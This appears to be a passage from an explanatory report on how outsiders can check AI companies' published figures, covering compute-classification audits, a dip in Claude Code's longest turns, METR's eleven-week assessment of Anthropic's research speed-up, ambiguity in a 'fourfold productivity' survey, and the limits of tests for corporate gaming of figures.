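Thirty projects are far too few to measure a share, but they can be enough to reveal misclassification. If companies have misclassified 10% of the computing power in that category, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects is misclassified is 96%. If they have misclassified 2%, the chance is 45%. Somebody still has to recognise the project as misclassified, and Dean and Larsen say the definition of capabilities work has many edge cases. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown of AI development, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the audits.

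### When the longest turns got shorter

Most odd movements in a figure will have innocent causes, which even the company can find hard to identify. One example is the decline in Claude Code's longest turns after mid-January 2026, from over 45 minutes to perhaps 42. No penalty depended on the figure, and Anthropic itself pointed out the decline.

Anthropic thought the most likely cause was a combination of new users, people returning from holiday hobby projects to work, and other factors it hadn't identified. The study measures only the net result of changes in users, tasks and the product, so Anthropic couldn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

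An influx of new users can lower the figure even if nobody changes how they use the agent. Suppose newcomers account for half of all turns and never let the agent work for more than half an hour. The longest 0.1% of all turns are then the longest 0.2% of existing users' turns. That group starts at a shorter length, so the published figure falls.

An analyst with access to the logs could test this by following only the accounts that existed before January. If their longest turns stayed at 45 minutes, the newcomers explain the decline. If their turns got shorter too, the analyst could compare those accounts' work projects before and after the holidays. A decline within the same accounts and the same kind of work would point to a change in the product or the measurement, which the release notes might explain. The analyst could also check whether the dip recurs with the next holiday season.

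A new model can have the opposite effect. Jellyfish Research found that the longest turns on Claude Opus 4.7 spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 minutes by late April. Early adopters are probably often the heaviest users, so a decline after a launch is normal.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the best evidence on what an outsider with wide access can learn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026)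 adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. An auditor who published only the confidence interval would have made the estimate look more certain than it was.

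Most of the team accepted the headline estimate of a doubling, which applies only to well-specified tasks. The team said it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate either, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the released models could attribute the rise to a leap by one model, Claude Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule this out. METR could include the unreleased models because it knew when each model became available to Anthropic's staff.

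METR could also compare Anthropic's public wording with its private wording. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version that its central estimate was just below two, that this was more likely too high than too low, and that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

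The wording mattered because two is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated" progress. However, one estimate just under a threshold is not crowding, and with this much uncertainty nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic also soon changed its August wording. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes an early November filing for Anthropic's share listing, which said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, had already concluded from METR's report that the company had crossed it.

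According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted evidence that included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are also missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Publishing the details could help rivals speed up, which is a real drawback, but without them the public has to trust METR's judgment on the most important question.

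Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic itself dropped the planned check of its safety computing before METR reached a conclusion, so the company's 6% estimate remains unverified. An outsider can't tell from the cancellation whether the estimate is accurate, since a company might drop a check because of cost, confidentiality or time.

METR's independence also has limits. It disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. After a 2025 pilot review, METR had warned that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. An assessor that relies on a company's goodwill can readily find honest mistakes but would struggle to find deliberate ones.

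### What "four times more productive" means

Outsiders with no access have still found weaknesses in a figure. For the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that staff put their productivity gain from the model at about fourfold. Redwood Research objected that the company had published almost nothing about the survey, including the question it asked and how long people spent answering. The answer depends heavily on which of these the staff had in mind:

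- **Faster staff:** AI is worth as much as having everyone work four times as fast.
- **More staff:** AI is worth as much as employing four times as many people, which is much less useful, because a larger team has to coordinate and can't speed up work that has to happen in order.
- **The same work without AI:** last week's work would have taken four weeks by hand. Someone could honestly say this about work that they would never have done by hand.
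- **Share of work:** AI does three quarters of it, by some count such as lines of code.

Redwood Research also tested whether the survey fits Anthropic's other statements. In its rough model, research staff who work *L* times as fast, with the same computing power for experiments, speed up overall AI progress by a factor of about

⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

The last third is progress that comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. If *L* is 4, progress is about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an *L* of about 5.3. But Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would require a gain roughly ten times the one it observed, or about 40. Either the survey measured something other than faster staff, or Anthropic's model of AI progress is very different from Redwood Research's.

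In October, Anthropic staff put their gain at about twelvefold in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. With an *L* of 12, the same formula gives a speed-up of about 2.9, well above METR's estimate of two. Cotra uses a different model, in which new ideas become harder to find as research speeds up, so staff need a growing boost to keep progress at twice its old rate. She estimates that the boost is now about tenfold, close to the poll figure. A mismatch between two figures can therefore come from a fault in the model that connects them. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right.

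Redwood Research would like a third party to run such surveys in the same way at every company, preferably asking people who understand exactly what the question means. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raises a similar problem with the internal survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which was part of the substantial evidence in the report that the public couldn't see. Readers can't properly criticise a survey question unless it is published.

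### What the tests can't settle

None of these tests can show why a company changed a figure. The old classifier can show that a new sentence in a prompt moved 80 tasks, but the person who wrote the sentence may have thought it interpreted the scale better. Dean and Larsen note that a company can distort its compute figures without explicit deception, for instance by misclassifying borderline work, and that staff could conspire without their leaders' knowledge. An executive may therefore sign a false report in good faith. Evidence of intent would have to come from emails, drafts and witnesses, which a company is unlikely to provide voluntarily. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR assessment, and an investigation of motives would need similar legal power.

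Some gaming would also escape every test. If a company had used a flattering definition since it first published a figure, there would be no jump in it and no old classifier to rerun. Re-rating a sample would expose the company only if the raters used a rubric it hadn't written, and no sample can include work that leaves no record.

If gaming is rare, most of the figures a test flags may be honest. Suppose a regulator tests 100 published figures, of which ten are gamed, and the test flags 80% of the gamed figures and 20% of the honest ones. It then flags 26 figures, of which only eight are gamed. The regulator can ask for a corrected or better-explained figure in all 26 cases without accusing anyone. It could reserve full investigations for companies that hid a change of definition, or whose unexplained changes keep favouring them.
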